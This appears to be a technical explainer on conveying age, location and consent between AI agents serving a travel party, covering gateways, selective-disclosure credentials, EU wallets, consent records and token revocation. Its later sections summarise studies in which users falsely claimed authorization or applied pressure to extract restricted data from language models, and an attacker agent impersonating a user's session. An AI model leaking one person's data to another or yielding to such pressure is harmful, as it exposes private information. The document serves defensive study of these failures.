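
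Many operators reach models through a gateway, a service that routes requests to several providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the developer sets a single value, "safetyIdentifier", and Vercel's gateway translates it for the provider that serves the request. OpenAI's models and models served by Meta receive it as "safety_identifier", and Anthropic's models receive it as "metadata.user_id". Vercel does not list Google's own models among the recipients.

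If one provider fails and the gateway switches to another, it sends the second provider the same value. This keeps Anna's requests traceable, but two providers then have the same identifier for her.

Vercel limits the value to 64 characters and, in its version of the Chat Completions API, cuts off anything longer. A common hash, SHA-256, is exactly 64 characters long in its usual hexadecimal form. If the health company hashed the booking number and added "-17" for traveller 17, that API would cut off the suffix, and all 30 travellers would unintentionally share one identifier.

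Other code can also override the intended value, because an identifier set specifically for OpenAI or Anthropic takes precedence over Vercel's general setting. If a shared library always sets the OpenAI identifier to "health-agent", OpenAI receives that value for every traveller, even when the rest of the code correctly supplies Anna's.

Some requests don't carry the general identifier. To find relevant articles, the health agent might convert Anna's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Vercel does not forward "safetyIdentifier" on embedding requests. The developer has to put Anna's ID in the older "user" field, which Vercel passes only to OpenAI's embedding models. Other gateways, such as OpenRouter, may treat the fields differently, so an operator that switches gateways has to check again what each provider receives.

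## Conveying age, location and consent in a form that can be checked

A per-user identifier doesn't establish Anna's age, location or consent, so the health agent has to learn these facts some other way. How far it can rely on them depends on who stated them and what that party checked.

### Four ways to learn a fact

If the health agent needs to know whether Anna is 18 or over, the travel assistant can declare it by writing "18 or over" in the request. Like a location sent through an A2A extension, that value might be only a guess. If the travel company signs it, no intermediary can change it unnoticed, but the company may still be wrong. California's age signal also starts as a declaration, although the law gives it special weight. Europe may be stricter. *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), an account by the law firm Michael Kyprianou & Co., reports that a European Commission proposal would bar chatbot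 providers from relying on users' own statements of age.

A third party that has checked Anna's documents, such as a bank or a government office, can sign a statement of her age. The travel assistant can't forge the statement, but it could attach a genuine one about somebody else.

Anna can also prove the fact herself. Her phone holds the signed statement and a secret key, which it uses to answer a fresh challenge from the health agent. A copy of the statement is useless without the key, but an adult can still lend her phone to a child.

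Finally, the health agent can infer Anna's age from the text it receives.

| Method | Who can give a false answer | What it reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller declares | The person, the organiser, the calling agent or its operator | Whatever the caller includes | Almost nothing |
| Third party signs | The third party, someone who deceives it, or a caller who attaches the wrong person's statement | The signed facts; the third party may also learn who receives them | An agreement with the third party, and a way to match the statement to the person |
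| Person proves | Someone using another person's phone, or a dishonest issuer | As little as one yes or no | A suitable app, a check by the issuer, and the person's attention |
| Called agent infers | Anyone who shapes the text; the model can also err with no one lying | Nothing new to the caller, but the called agent has to analyse the person's words | Computing time, and mistakes that fall on users |

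Inference is no use for consent, because no writing style shows that Anna agreed to anything.

### Proving "over 18" without a name or birth date

Selective disclosure lets a person reveal one fact from a signed credential and hide the rest. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (RFC 9901; Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a format for this called SD-JWT.

Suppose a government office issues Anna a credential containing her name, her birth date and the fact that she is over 18. For each fact, the office's software combines a random value (the salt), the name of the fact and its value:

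```json
["(random salt)", "age_over_18", true]
```

The software hashes each combination and signs a token that contains only the hashes:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://id.government.example",
  "exp": 1798761600,
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "_sd": [
    "(hash of the name entry)",
    "(hash of the birth-date entry)",
    "(hash of the over-18 entry)"
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(Anna's public key)" }
}
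```

Anna's wallet, an app that stores credentials, receives the signed token and the three original entries. A check then works as follows:

1. The health agent asks whether she is over 18 and includes a random number that it will use only once.
2. The wallet shows Anna who is asking and what they want to know, and she approves.
3. The wallet sends the signed token and the over-18 entry. It also signs the random number, the health agent's address and the time with Anna's secret key.
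4. The health agent verifies the government's signature, hashes the entry and looks for the result among the signed hashes.
5. It checks the wallet's signature against the public key in the token. If this matches, the answer came from the device that holds the credential and is a response to this request.

The name and birth date remain hidden. The salt stops anyone from finding Anna's birth date by hashing the roughly 36,500 dates in a century. The wallet can't work out "over 18" from the hidden birth date, so the issuer must have signed that answer as a separate fact.

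Under the check in step 5, the health agent should not accept a proof that the travel company requested, because the wallet's signature covers the travel company's address and random number. The travel company can only report that it checked Anna's age, and that report is a declaration. The health agent can accept the report or ask Anna for a new proof.

DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes an A2A extension that lets an agent request a credential in the middle of a task. The health agent pauses the task and attaches a credential request. The travel assistant passes the request to Anna's wallet and returns the wallet's answer. DSR, the software company that designed the extension, has to get it accepted as experimental before A2A's steering committee can vote to make it official.

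Services can still trace Anna when she uses selective disclosure, because the token's signature, hashes and public key are the same each time she presents it. Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* cites a warning, in a study for the German consumer federation, that services could pool such credentials and follow a person from one service to another. An issuer can reduce this risk by giving the wallet many single-use copies with different salts and keys. A zero-knowledge proof reduces it further, because the wallet proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential for someone over 18 without showing the credential or its signature.

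### How far the European app and wallets have got

The European Union is developing two systems that could supply such proofs. One is an age-verification app, for which the European Commission publishes a blueprint that governments and companies can adapt. Its page *The EU approach to age verification* dates the blueprint to July 2025 and a feature-ready version to 15 April 2026. The app proves that a user is over 18, and developers can adapt it to other thresholds, such as 13. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) asks member states to offer a version by 31 December 2026, as a separate app or within a wallet. By default, a service should receive only a true or false answer.

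Several EU governments are reluctant to adopt the EU's age verification app. Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app, but member states are wary* cites a Politico report that Ireland, France and Poland prefer their own software and that Germany doesn't plan to introduce the app. Estonia objected to security flaws that emerged within hours of the April announcement. The Commission says it has fixed them.

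The other system is the European Digital Identity Wallet, which can hold many kinds of credentials. According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), every member state must provide a wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept it a year later. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark considered themselves ready, six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs and Bulgaria expected to miss the deadline. In late November, only Italy, Denmark and France had live wallets, according to Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public with legally valid driving licenses*. Germany was aiming for 2 January 2027. Romania's wallet, which includes an age check, will open to the public on 14 January 2027, according to Biometric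 Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*.

Even a working wallet may not give the health agent a usable answer. The "over 18" fact is optional in the wallets' common identity data. In Biometric Update's *hashID launches digital wallet with privacy-first age checks and encrypted messaging*, the head of a Spanish wallet company explains that the fact has different names in the two main credential formats, and that the Commission's app uses a third type of credential. He hopes to charge less than one euro cent per check, but a company would first have to adapt its software for each country. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that companies not registered in a member state cannot sign up to request wallet data, which would exclude an American health company. In November, the Commission's public register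 listed no wallet as certified.

The European systems are of little use to the party of 30 in late 2026. The ten travellers from Germany have no national wallet yet, and the wallets are not meant for the 20 who live in California. California's mobile driving licence uses an international format that can also show that someone is over a certain age without disclosing anything else, but it won't help with most children.

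The EU's proof-of-age credential confirms that its holder is above an age threshold, so it can prove that someone is an adult but not that someone is a child. A 15-year-old might prove that he is over 13, but if he can't prove that he is over 16, the health agent can't tell whether he is a child or an adult without a wallet. The agent can protect him by treating everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise. It should then offer adults another way to prove their age, because wallets are optional.

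People can also get help to pass a check. An EU official in Geo News' *EU says age-check app 'ready' in push to protect children online* (2026) accepted that a child might ask an older sister for help, but said the aim was to prevent unintended exposure, not to police people. Paul Moore, who tested the app's security, argues in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* that a proof detached from identity can't show whose age it confirms. That objection is stronger for an agent chain than for a website, because the health agent has no direct contact with the person who supposedly answered.

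### Per-recipient pseudonyms

If the party's request arrives with 26 anonymous proofs of "over 18" that the health agent can't link to one another, the agent can't tell whether 26 adults each supplied one or the organiser supplied all 26.

A per-recipient pseudonym can solve this without revealing names. It is an identifier that stays the same whenever Anna deals with the health company but differs for every other company. An identity provider can compute it with a keyed hash:

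```text
pseudonym = keyed_hash(secret key, recipient + person's account number)
```

For Anna, the inputs might be "advice.health.example" and "customer-30711". The clinic would receive a different value because it is a different recipient. OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard, calls such values pairwise identifiers, and Microsoft's application-specific "sub" values work the same way.

The identity provider can still link all of Anna's pseudonyms, which may be acceptable if it is her bank but less so if it is her employer. Germany's electronic identity card works without a central service that holds them all. Its chip computes a pseudonym for each service, and the card can separately confirm that its holder has reached a given age. The online function is available only from age 16, so it can't identify younger travellers. A replacement card produces new pseudonyms, so any consent recorded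 under an old one would no longer be linked to the traveller. The first version of Germany's wallet will not support pseudonymous logins.

A pseudonym protects a traveller's identity less when it is sent with other facts. If the health agent also receives the flight number and the traveller's age, 12, the travel company and perhaps a few classmates could identify the traveller as the only child that age on the booking. The health agent should therefore request the age and country but not the booking details.

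### Checking where someone is

Websites often estimate a visitor's country from the network address of the visitor's device. The health agent instead sees the address of the travel company's server, which may be in Ireland while all 30 travellers are in Kenya, so it has to get the travellers' location from someone closer to them.

Residence is easier to establish than present location because governments already record it. Italy's wallet, for example, can store a certificate of residence. A certificate officially signed last month is good evidence of where someone lives, but it doesn't show where they are today.

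With Anna's permission, the travel assistant can get her present location from her phone and declare it. Mobile operators can provide an independent check. CAMARA, a project that defines common interfaces to operators' networks, has one that lets an approved company check whether a phone is roaming and, if so, in which country. The operator's answer is harder to falsify than a location reported by an app, but it locates only the phone, which may not be with Anna. The check also requires an agreement with the operator, and the operator learns who is asking about Anna.

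A location value should therefore include its source and the time of the observation, which a bare "DE" does not.

### Inferring age from another agent's text

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, patterns of use and the age the user gave. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT applies safer settings when these signals leave the user's age uncertain. OpenAI's announcement gave no error rate.

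Schler, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging*, trained software on tens of thousands of blogs to recognise a blogger's age group from style and content. It distinguished bloggers aged 13 to 17 from those aged 23 to 27 with 87.3% accuracy, and from those in their thirties and forties with more than 96%. With all three groups together, accuracy was about 76%. Accuracy would probably be lower for the health agent. The study left out bloggers aged 18 to 22, so the software never had to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Blogs also contain far more text than one question about vaccinations.

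Even 87.3% accuracy would protect the party poorly. If errors were equally common among adults and minors, the health agent would on average treat about 3.3 of the 26 adults as minors and 0.5 of the four minors as adults, or about one missed minor for every two such parties.

Accuracy will fall further when another agent writes the message. Suppose a traveller types, "do i need jabs for kenya?? going w school in oct lol", and the assistant sends, "Please advise on vaccinations for travel to Kenya in October." This removes the traveller's slang and punctuation, along with the mention of school. A language model can still estimate an age from the assistant's message, but the estimate would mostly reflect the assistant's style. Account-level signals are no better, because the account with the health company belongs to the travel company and is active day and night.

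The travel assistant has the user's original words and perhaps months of conversation, so it should make any inference about the user's age. It should label the result as inferred and state how confident it is, because the health agent might otherwise mistake a guess for a birth date from a passport. The health agent can treat signs that the user may be a child as a reason to add protections, but an inference that the user is probably an adult is only a weak reason to remove them. If the text it receives contains a phrase that suggests a child is writing, such as "my teacher says", the health agent should apply the child settings or ask about age, even if the travel assistant declared the user an adult.

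### What a consent record must hold

A field such as `"consent": true` gives the health agent nothing to check. It doesn't show who agreed, to what, or whether the agreement still stands. A useful record for Anna might look like this:

```json
{
  "record_id": "c-5520",
  "person": "p-81f3",
  "given_by": "self",
  "collected_by": "travel.example",
  "recipient": "advice.health.example",
  "data": ["health conditions", "vaccination history"],
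  "purpose": "vaccination advice for one trip",
  "notice": "https://travel.example/notices/health-v3",
  "given_at": "2026-09-02T14:10:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-11-30T00:00:00Z",
  "withdraw_at": "https://travel.example/consent/c-5520",
  "status_at": "https://travel.example/status/c-5520"
}
```

The "person" field holds the pseudonym that identifies Anna to the health company. The same pseudonym must appear in the token or request so that the agent can match it to the record. The "given_by" field would give the parent's role if a parent had agreed for a child. The recipient and purpose prevent a hotel from reusing the record, or the health company from using it to justify advertising. The "notice" field identifies the exact text Anna saw. The record lists categories of data rather than her diagnosis, because mentioning asthma would disclose the information the record is meant to protect.

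The field names here are illustrative. ISO/IEC TS 27560 (2023), a technical specification, describes what a consent record should contain, including the person, the parties, the purposes, the time and the means of withdrawal. It also covers receipts, copies that the person can keep. Because it doesn't impose one file format, the two companies would still have to agree on how to write each field.

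A signature from the travel company would stop others from altering the record, but the company could still have recorded consent that Anna never gave. Evidence from her own wallet is better. OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, the protocol behind DSR's extension, lets a company include transaction details in its request. A wallet that supports this feature can show Anna the details and include a hash of them in what it signs. If the details contain the consent text, the health agent receives evidence that those particular words were approved on her device, though not that she read them.

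Refusals need to be recorded too, or the health agent needs at least a clear rule for handling a missing record. If it finds no valid record for a traveller, it should treat the traveller as having refused.

### Online advertising as a precedent

Advertising companies have passed age, location and consent between machines for years. When someone opens a web page or app, the publisher's software can auction the advertising space automatically by sending a bid request, which an exchange passes to many possible buyers. OpenRTB, the industry's main format for these requests, describes that person with a location object, a "consent" field, and a "coppa" flag that marks traffic covered by the US children's privacy rule.

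The location object is better designed than the usual country code because it has fields for the source of the location (GPS, a network address or the user) and the number of seconds since the device determined it. An agent protocol could copy both fields.

In Europe, the "consent" field usually contains a string defined by the Transparency and Consent Framework, which the trade association IAB Europe runs. A cookie banner records the visitor's choices and encodes them as a series of bits for purposes and companies. The string has no signature, so a buyer has to trust the banner and every company that handled the string.

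Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, tested whether consent strings matched what users chose. They crawled 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 with banners that used the framework. An automated browser found that on 141 of these sites, about 10%, the string already recorded consent before anyone had clicked. On 560 sites, the researchers also operated the banners by hand, refused consent wherever they could, and compared their choices with the string. They found 27 sites that stored consent after an explicit refusal. Another 236 had pre-ticked boxes. Of the 560 sites, 54% had at least one suspected violation.

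The 54% includes banners that pressed people to agree or gave them no way to refuse, so it is not the share of false strings. The study tested an early version of the framework, and the rates may have changed. But a signature would not have solved the problem on the 141 and 27 sites, because the software created a false record. Anyone connecting two agents can repeat the test with little effort by refusing consent in the travel app and reading what reaches the health agent.

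The framework also led to a dispute over who is responsible for the consent string. Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in February 2022. On appeal, a Brussels court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in case C-604/22 on 7 March 2024. The Court held that the string is personal data when someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as a network address, even if IAB Europe can't make the link alone. It also held that IAB Europe can be a joint controller when its members record users' preferences, since its rules influence why and how they do so, but that it is not automatically responsible for what advertisers later do with the data.

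On 14 May 2025, the Brussels court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds but reached similar conclusions about the string and upheld the fine. It rejected the finding that IAB Europe was also a joint controller for the advertising auctions.

Under the ruling, replacing Anna's name with "p-81f3" probably won't take her consent record outside privacy law, because the travel company can still link the code to her. An organisation that sets binding rules for recording consent between agents could also become partly responsible for that recording. A group that only publishes a list of optional fields would have less influence and a better argument that it is not a controller.

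Other features of advertising don't apply to agents. A bid request leads to a decision in a fraction of a second, whereas a health agent can pause its task and ask Anna. An exchange may send one person's details to many buyers, while the travel assistant normally chooses one health agent and can insist on a contract. The stakes also differ, since a child mistaken for an adult might receive the wrong medical advice rather than just the wrong advertisement.

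### Withdrawing consent while tokens are in use

Suppose Anna's request passes from the travel assistant to the health agent, then to the clinic's agent and the pharmacy's agent. Each step uses a new token that lasts 60 minutes, and no server checks her consent again when it issues one. Anna withdraws her consent just after noon.

| Token for | Issued | Expires if each gets a fresh 60 minutes | Expires if capped at the first token's expiry |
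|---|---|---|---|
| Health agent | 12:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| Clinic's agent | Just before 13:00 | Just before 14:00 | 13:00 |
| Pharmacy's agent | Just before 14:00 | Just before 15:00 | Never issued |

In the worst case, the agents can keep using the withdrawn consent for almost 180 minutes. More generally, a chain of *n* tokens that each last *L* minutes can extend it to *n* × *L*. If no token may outlast the one exchanged for it, the limit is *L*, here 60 minutes. An authorization server can apply this rule with one calculation:

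```text
new expiry = earlier of (now + 60 minutes) and (incoming token's expiry)
```

Each server needs only the token it receives, so the first expiry time limits the whole chain. An agent late in the chain may therefore have only a few minutes to finish. For a longer task, the agents must go back to the start for a new token, which is also a good time to check Anna's consent. A refresh token would bypass the time limit unless the server checks her consent every time someone uses it.

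Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay further, but the servers have to issue many more of them. With a cap and five-minute tokens, withdrawn consent remains usable for at most five minutes, plus any allowance the receivers make for inaccurate clocks.

To stop access sooner, the health agent needs a revocation signal, which tells it that a token or consent record is no longer valid. It can get one in several ways:

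- **Asking before each use.** With token introspection (RFC 7662), the health agent asks the authorization server whether a token is still active. The answer is current, but the server learns about every use and has to be available.
- **Downloading a status list.** An issuer publishes a compressed list in which each credential has a numbered position, and the health agent looks up Anna's. The issuer doesn't learn whose status the agent checked. The information is only as recent as the last download.
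- **Receiving a notice.** Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, one company sends another a signed message when something changes. This can take seconds, but only if the companies have set up the connection beforehand and the message arrives. The framework's standard events for continuous access cover ended sessions and changed token claims. They don't include withdrawn consent, so the companies would have to define that event themselves.

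These work only if the withdrawal reaches the system that sends the signal. If Anna presses "withdraw" in the travel app and the app updates only its own database, the health company's authorization server will still report her token as active. Putting the consent record's number in the token would let the server find every token that depends on that record.

Revoking a token also doesn't delete what an agent has already received. The health agent may have a record of Anna's asthma in its conversation log, and the clinic's agent may have copied it into a file. Each agent has to record where it sent her details, pass the withdrawal on to those recipients, and stop any use that depended on her consent. If the health agent can't find out whether her consent is still valid, it should give her the general advice for Kenya without using her medical details.

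## Handling one request that stands for many people

A bundled request is a single request made on behalf of several end users. If consent records are missing from it, the answer can change for everyone. For example, if three of 30 travellers refused the use of their health notes, the health agent might withhold personal advice from all 30, or use all 30 sets of notes because it can't tell which three to leave out. When the agent deals with one traveller at a time, a missing record affects only that traveller's answer.

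Bundling travellers' requests makes sense because one message uses fewer resources than 30, and because some questions have only one answer for the whole party, such as which day everyone can visit a clinic. How well the receiving agent can protect each traveller depends first on the kind of bundle it receives.

### Four kinds of bundle

| Kind | Example from the trip | Main risk to an individual |
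|---|---|---|
| Separable items | Each of the 30 travellers asks which vaccinations they need | One person's details affect or appear in another's answer |
| Joint result | The party wants one clinic appointment that suits everyone | Everyone sees a result that depends on private details |
| Group summary | The organiser asks how many travellers have asthma | A small or changing number reveals one person |
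| Shared session | Travellers take turns typing in one group chat | The agent confuses speakers, or tells one what another said |

The agent can take separable items apart and lose little except time.

When a group needs one shared result, the agent can work out each traveller's constraint separately and combine only the constraints. To find a clinic date, it needs the days traveller 9 is free, Tuesday and Thursday, but not the fact that he has hospital treatment on the other days. Ordinary software can then find a date that suits everyone.

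A group summary can expose someone without naming them. If an agent reports that seven of 30 travellers have asthma, then reports six of 29 after Anna cancels, anyone who knows she cancelled can work out that she has asthma. The agent should leave people who refused consent out of the count, withhold very small counts, and be wary of repeated questions about nearly the same group.

In a shared session, the agent has to know which traveller sent each message. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assigns the same role to every message from the calling side, so each message also needs an identifier for the traveller. The specification lets an agent keep a model's conversation history under a context ID, and new tasks with that ID can inherit the history. If the travel assistant uses one context ID for the whole party, traveller 12's question may join a conversation that already mentions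 Anna's asthma. When the travellers don't need to talk to one another, a separate context ID for each is a simple precaution.

### Five conditions for protecting each person

If five conditions hold, a bundle can protect each traveller as well as a separate request would. In each of the following cases, exactly one condition fails.

A request made for several people must show which details belong to which person. Suppose the health agent has a signed age and consent record for every traveller and can answer each one privately, but the question it receives is, "We've had upset stomachs since last night, and one of us takes blood thinners." The agent can't tell who takes the blood thinners, so it can't warn the right person.

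Each fact must be linked to an identifiable person. Suppose the organiser forwards 30 numbered questions and a signed note that four travellers are under 18. Even if the note is accurate, the agent can't tell whether question 14 comes from a child.

The facts must also be trustworthy. Each question may come with the asker's age, but if the booking form accepted only adults, the organiser may have entered everyone as 18 or over. The agent then applies adult rules to a 12-year-old without any technical error. A wrong user ID has the same effect. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a memory service for several agents that uses a user ID to decide what to reveal. If an attacker's agent registered itself as a user's most recent session, the service might apply its access rule correctly to the wrong user. The paper names this attack but doesn't test it.

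Each traveller's output must be separable from the others'. The health agent might answer each traveller in isolation but then put all 30 answers into one A2A task. The specification requires the agent to send the same events to every subscriber to a task, so if the travellers' apps subscribe to this one, each traveller receives everyone's medical advice. A single PDF for the party would cause the same problem.

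Finally, one traveller's information must not leak to another through the shared context, which is the text given to the model in one call. Even with 30 labelled questions, correct facts and 30 private answer channels, a call that contains everyone's health notes could produce this answer for traveller 9: "Like Anna, you should bring an inhaler."

How often models make such mistakes is a matter for experiment.

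### Language models serving several people at once

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks that involved several simulated users. In one task, the model guarded restricted information, such as a salary database, and had a list of the people who were allowed to see it. Users then asked for the information over as many as ten rounds. Some attackers claimed false authorization, applied pressure or played a role. The researchers measured how often unauthorized users learned nothing and how often authorized users got what they asked for. Four of the models show how far the two results can diverge:

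| Model | Protected from unauthorized users | Supplied to authorized users |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9% | 60.4% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 91.1% | 84.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 77.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.6-Sol kept almost every secret but failed about two in five people entitled to the information. Protection also weakened as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 99.7% in the first round and 91.1% by the tenth, so a short trial would have overstated its safety.

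The researchers then reran the same cases with one person speaking to the model at a time. All four models in this comparison served authorized users better, with GPT-5.2 improving most, from 60.3% to 99.5%. The effect on secrecy was mixed. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 68.1%, perhaps because legitimate users no longer reminded it of the rules. The protected information was still in the model's context during these runs, so giving each traveller a separate conversation isn't enough to protect private information if every conversation contains the whole party's notes.

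When scheduling a meeting, the best model succeeded 80.1% of the time, and success rates fell as groups grew from two people to 20. With the same constraints, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered from everyone's calendars. This supports collecting each traveller's constraints before combining them, as in the clinic example.

*GateMem* (2026) tests assistants whose memory many people share. It has 2,218 test questions and 91 simulated histories from medical, office, education and household settings, with about 13 people in each history. The test gives the model the asker's identity and the access rules, so it comes close to measuring leakage alone. With the full history in its prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91.4% of legitimate medical questions correctly. When it should have withheld information, it broke the rules 10.4% of the time in the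 medical setting and 33.9% of the time in the office setting.

Many failures involved indirect questions. In one medical case, a relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. Two memory systems gave supposedly redacted answers that still named a type of chart.

Retrieving only some of the history and applying access rules to the retrieval reduced violations, but it also reduced correct answers to legitimate questions. For GPT-5.4 on medical questions, violations fell from 25.0% with retrieval that ignored the rules to 10.9%, while correct answers to legitimate questions fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. The benchmark also tests whether assistants stop using information after someone asks them to delete it. With the full history, GPT-5.4 failed on 2.3% of the medical deletion questions and 11.4% of the household ones. A traveller who withdraws consent during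 a shared session therefore can't rely on telling the model to forget.

*GateMem* used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and on a sample the model's grades agreed closely with human reviewers' grades. Both studies used invented people and deliberate attempts to get round the rules, so their percentages don't predict how often a travel party would have a leak. The studies do show that writing the access rules in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent leaks.

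Training may be part of the reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers mostly train models on conversations with one user, so the models get little practice in tracking who is allowed to know what. It also cites an older result of about 40% leakage when models summarised meetings with several participants, even with explicit privacy instructions.

Software outside the model can do much better if it separates people and not just companies. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, a service that marked every memory as private exposed none to the wrong agent in 450 trials. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports on a service with looser controls, whose semantic search, which finds text by meaning, leaked information in 43.9% of 164 attempts that the service should have denied. When the caller used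 the company's key and asked for a record by its ID, the service returned the record every time. A key for the travel company would similarly fail to protect one traveller from another.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes designs that check roles or individual data fields before a model receives anything. The health agent's software should run the same kind of check and give the model only the data permitted for each call, so that privacy doesn't depend on the model withholding data it didn't need.

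### How quickly a bundle becomes mixed

Suppose 5% of users are minors, and each user's age is independent of the others'. The chance that a bundle of *n* users contains at least one minor is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If each user independently consents with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them consent is 0.9ⁿ.

| People in the bundle | At least one minor | A given adult shares it with a minor | Everyone consents |
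|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| 30 | 79% | 77% | 4% |

A characteristic that is rare among individuals is therefore likely to appear in a large enough bundle. A bundle is more likely than not to include someone who doesn't consent once it has seven people, and a minor once it has 14.

Children travel with families and schools, so the members of a real party aren't independent samples. If one bundle in 20 consisted entirely of minors and the rest entirely of adults, 5% of users would still be minors, but only 5% of bundles would contain one. An operator should count how many of its own bundles are mixed before deciding that a simple rule for all of them is practical.

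### Splitting the bundle into single calls

The most direct approach is to make a separate model call for each traveller, containing only that traveller's question, facts and notes. This prevents one traveller's information from leaking to another through the model's context, allows separate answers, and lets the model provider receive a separate safety identifier for each person. If the travel assistant splits the request, the health agent also never receives 30 people's details in one message.

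The main drawback of separate calls is repetition. If each call needs 2,000 units of text for common instructions and 100 for the traveller, 30 separate calls use 63,000 units, compared with 5,000 for one shared call. Splitting also can't supply missing information. If the caller has sent only totals, each traveller's age will still be unknown.

Separate calls don't always give better answers. When Yang and colleagues gave models only the highest-ranking user's request from a set of conflicting requests, Qwen3-30B's accuracy in carrying it out rose by 11.0 percentage points, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's fell by 7.1 points. Those tasks were about workplace authority, so the result may not apply to medical questions, but it is still a reason to check answer quality after splitting a request.

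### Grouping people by policy profile

People with the same policy profile are subject to the same rules, so the health agent can group them. Two age bands (adult and minor), two places and two consent states give at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, instead of 30 calls.

The travel company's totals fit many arrangements. Suppose it replaces them with one row per traveller, and these are the groups:

| Age band | Place | Health details | Travellers |
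|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | California | Agreed | 17 |
| Adult | California | Refused | 1 |
| Adult | Germany | Agreed | 7 |
| Adult | Germany | Refused | 1 |
| Minor | California | Agreed | 2 |
| Minor | California | Refused | 0 |
| Minor | Germany | Agreed | 1 |
| Minor | Germany | Refused | 1 |

Seven groups have at least one person in them, so the agent can make seven calls. In the earlier example, these would use 17,000 units of text, about a quarter of what 30 calls would use.

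The saving shrinks as profiles become more precise. Five yes-or-no facts give 32 possible profiles, more than the number of travellers. The number of facts can grow quickly if the agent records separate answers for advice, appointments and research instead of one answer for all health details.

Four of the seven groups have only one member. If the organiser receives a page headed "Advice for minors in Germany who refused", she can probably work out who refused. Separating the two Californian minors, who are 12 and 16, would raise the number of one-person groups to six. The agent should therefore keep its group labels internal and return answers by traveller.

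Grouping people only prevents the wrong rules from being applied to them. Seventeen adults may be subject to the same laws and still not want to share their medical histories. A grouped call suits a general question, such as which vaccinations a healthy adult from Germany needs for Kenya, but if the answer depends on someone's asthma, that person needs a separate call. A group also shares one safety identifier, so a provider's block could affect all its members.

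### Sending one token per person with one request

The travel assistant can send one message and still keep its contents separate. In A2A, a message can have many parts, each with its own metadata. The access token in the HTTP header can identify the travel company, while each part contains a signed statement about one traveller:

```json
{
  "messageId": "msg-88",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
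    {
      "text": "Which vaccinations do I need? I have asthma.",
      "metadata": {
        "https://travel.example/ext/person/v1": {
          "person": "p-81f3",
          "facts": "(signed statement about p-81f3)"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "text": "Can I take malaria tablets with my medicine?",
      "metadata": {
        "https://travel.example/ext/person/v1": {
          "person": "p-c20a",
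          "facts": "(signed statement about p-c20a)"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The health agent's software can verify each statement, match it to its question and start a separate model call for each one. The companies send fewer messages, and each question is still processed separately. They have to agree on the extension, because A2A doesn't define these fields.

The statements should contain facts, not access tokens, because a model or log might receive the tokens. The signature should also cover the question or a hash of it. Otherwise an intermediary could attach an adult's genuine statement to a child's question.

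#### Proposals for tokens with several subjects

A standard token has one subject. *Multi-Subject JWT* (Shekh-Yusef, 2021), a presentation to the OAuth working group, described cases in which one token needs several related subjects, such as a child and a parent who has authority over the child. *Multi-Subject JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Shekh-Yusef, 2022) proposed putting the primary subject in an outer token and the related subject in a token nested inside it, with separate claims for each. The 12-year-old's token could then also identify the parent who gave permission.

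By July 2022 the proposal was becoming more general. *JWT Embedded Tokens* (Shekh-Yusef, Hardt and De Marco, 2022) listed both parent-and-child pairs and several equal subjects as uses. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Embedded Tokens* (Shekh-Yusef, Hardt and De Marco, 2023) then described how to embed tokens from one or more issuers in another token. That version expired in June 2024 and never became a standard.

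A similar question came up in an OpenID working group in 2021. In *JWT Handling of edge case VCs*, a discussion of signed credentials with several subjects or none, one participant thought the question was out of scope for OpenID Connect as long as it concerned only those credentials, but that a more general question about tokens with several subjects might be in scope.

Even an accepted format would leave practical problems. Thirty signed tokens of 700 bytes each come to 21,000 bytes. Many web servers by default reject headers much larger than 8,000 bytes, so the tokens would probably have to go in the message body, as in the example above. Each traveller would also need an issuer that can identify them.

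#### Why a group claim does not give each member's age

Signing one statement about the whole party would be simpler, but it wouldn't show which members are minors. A group name such as `"group": "party-88"` contains no ages, and a count such as `"minors": 4` doesn't identify the minors. An average age can hide them entirely, since a party with an average age of 34 can include a 12-year-old.

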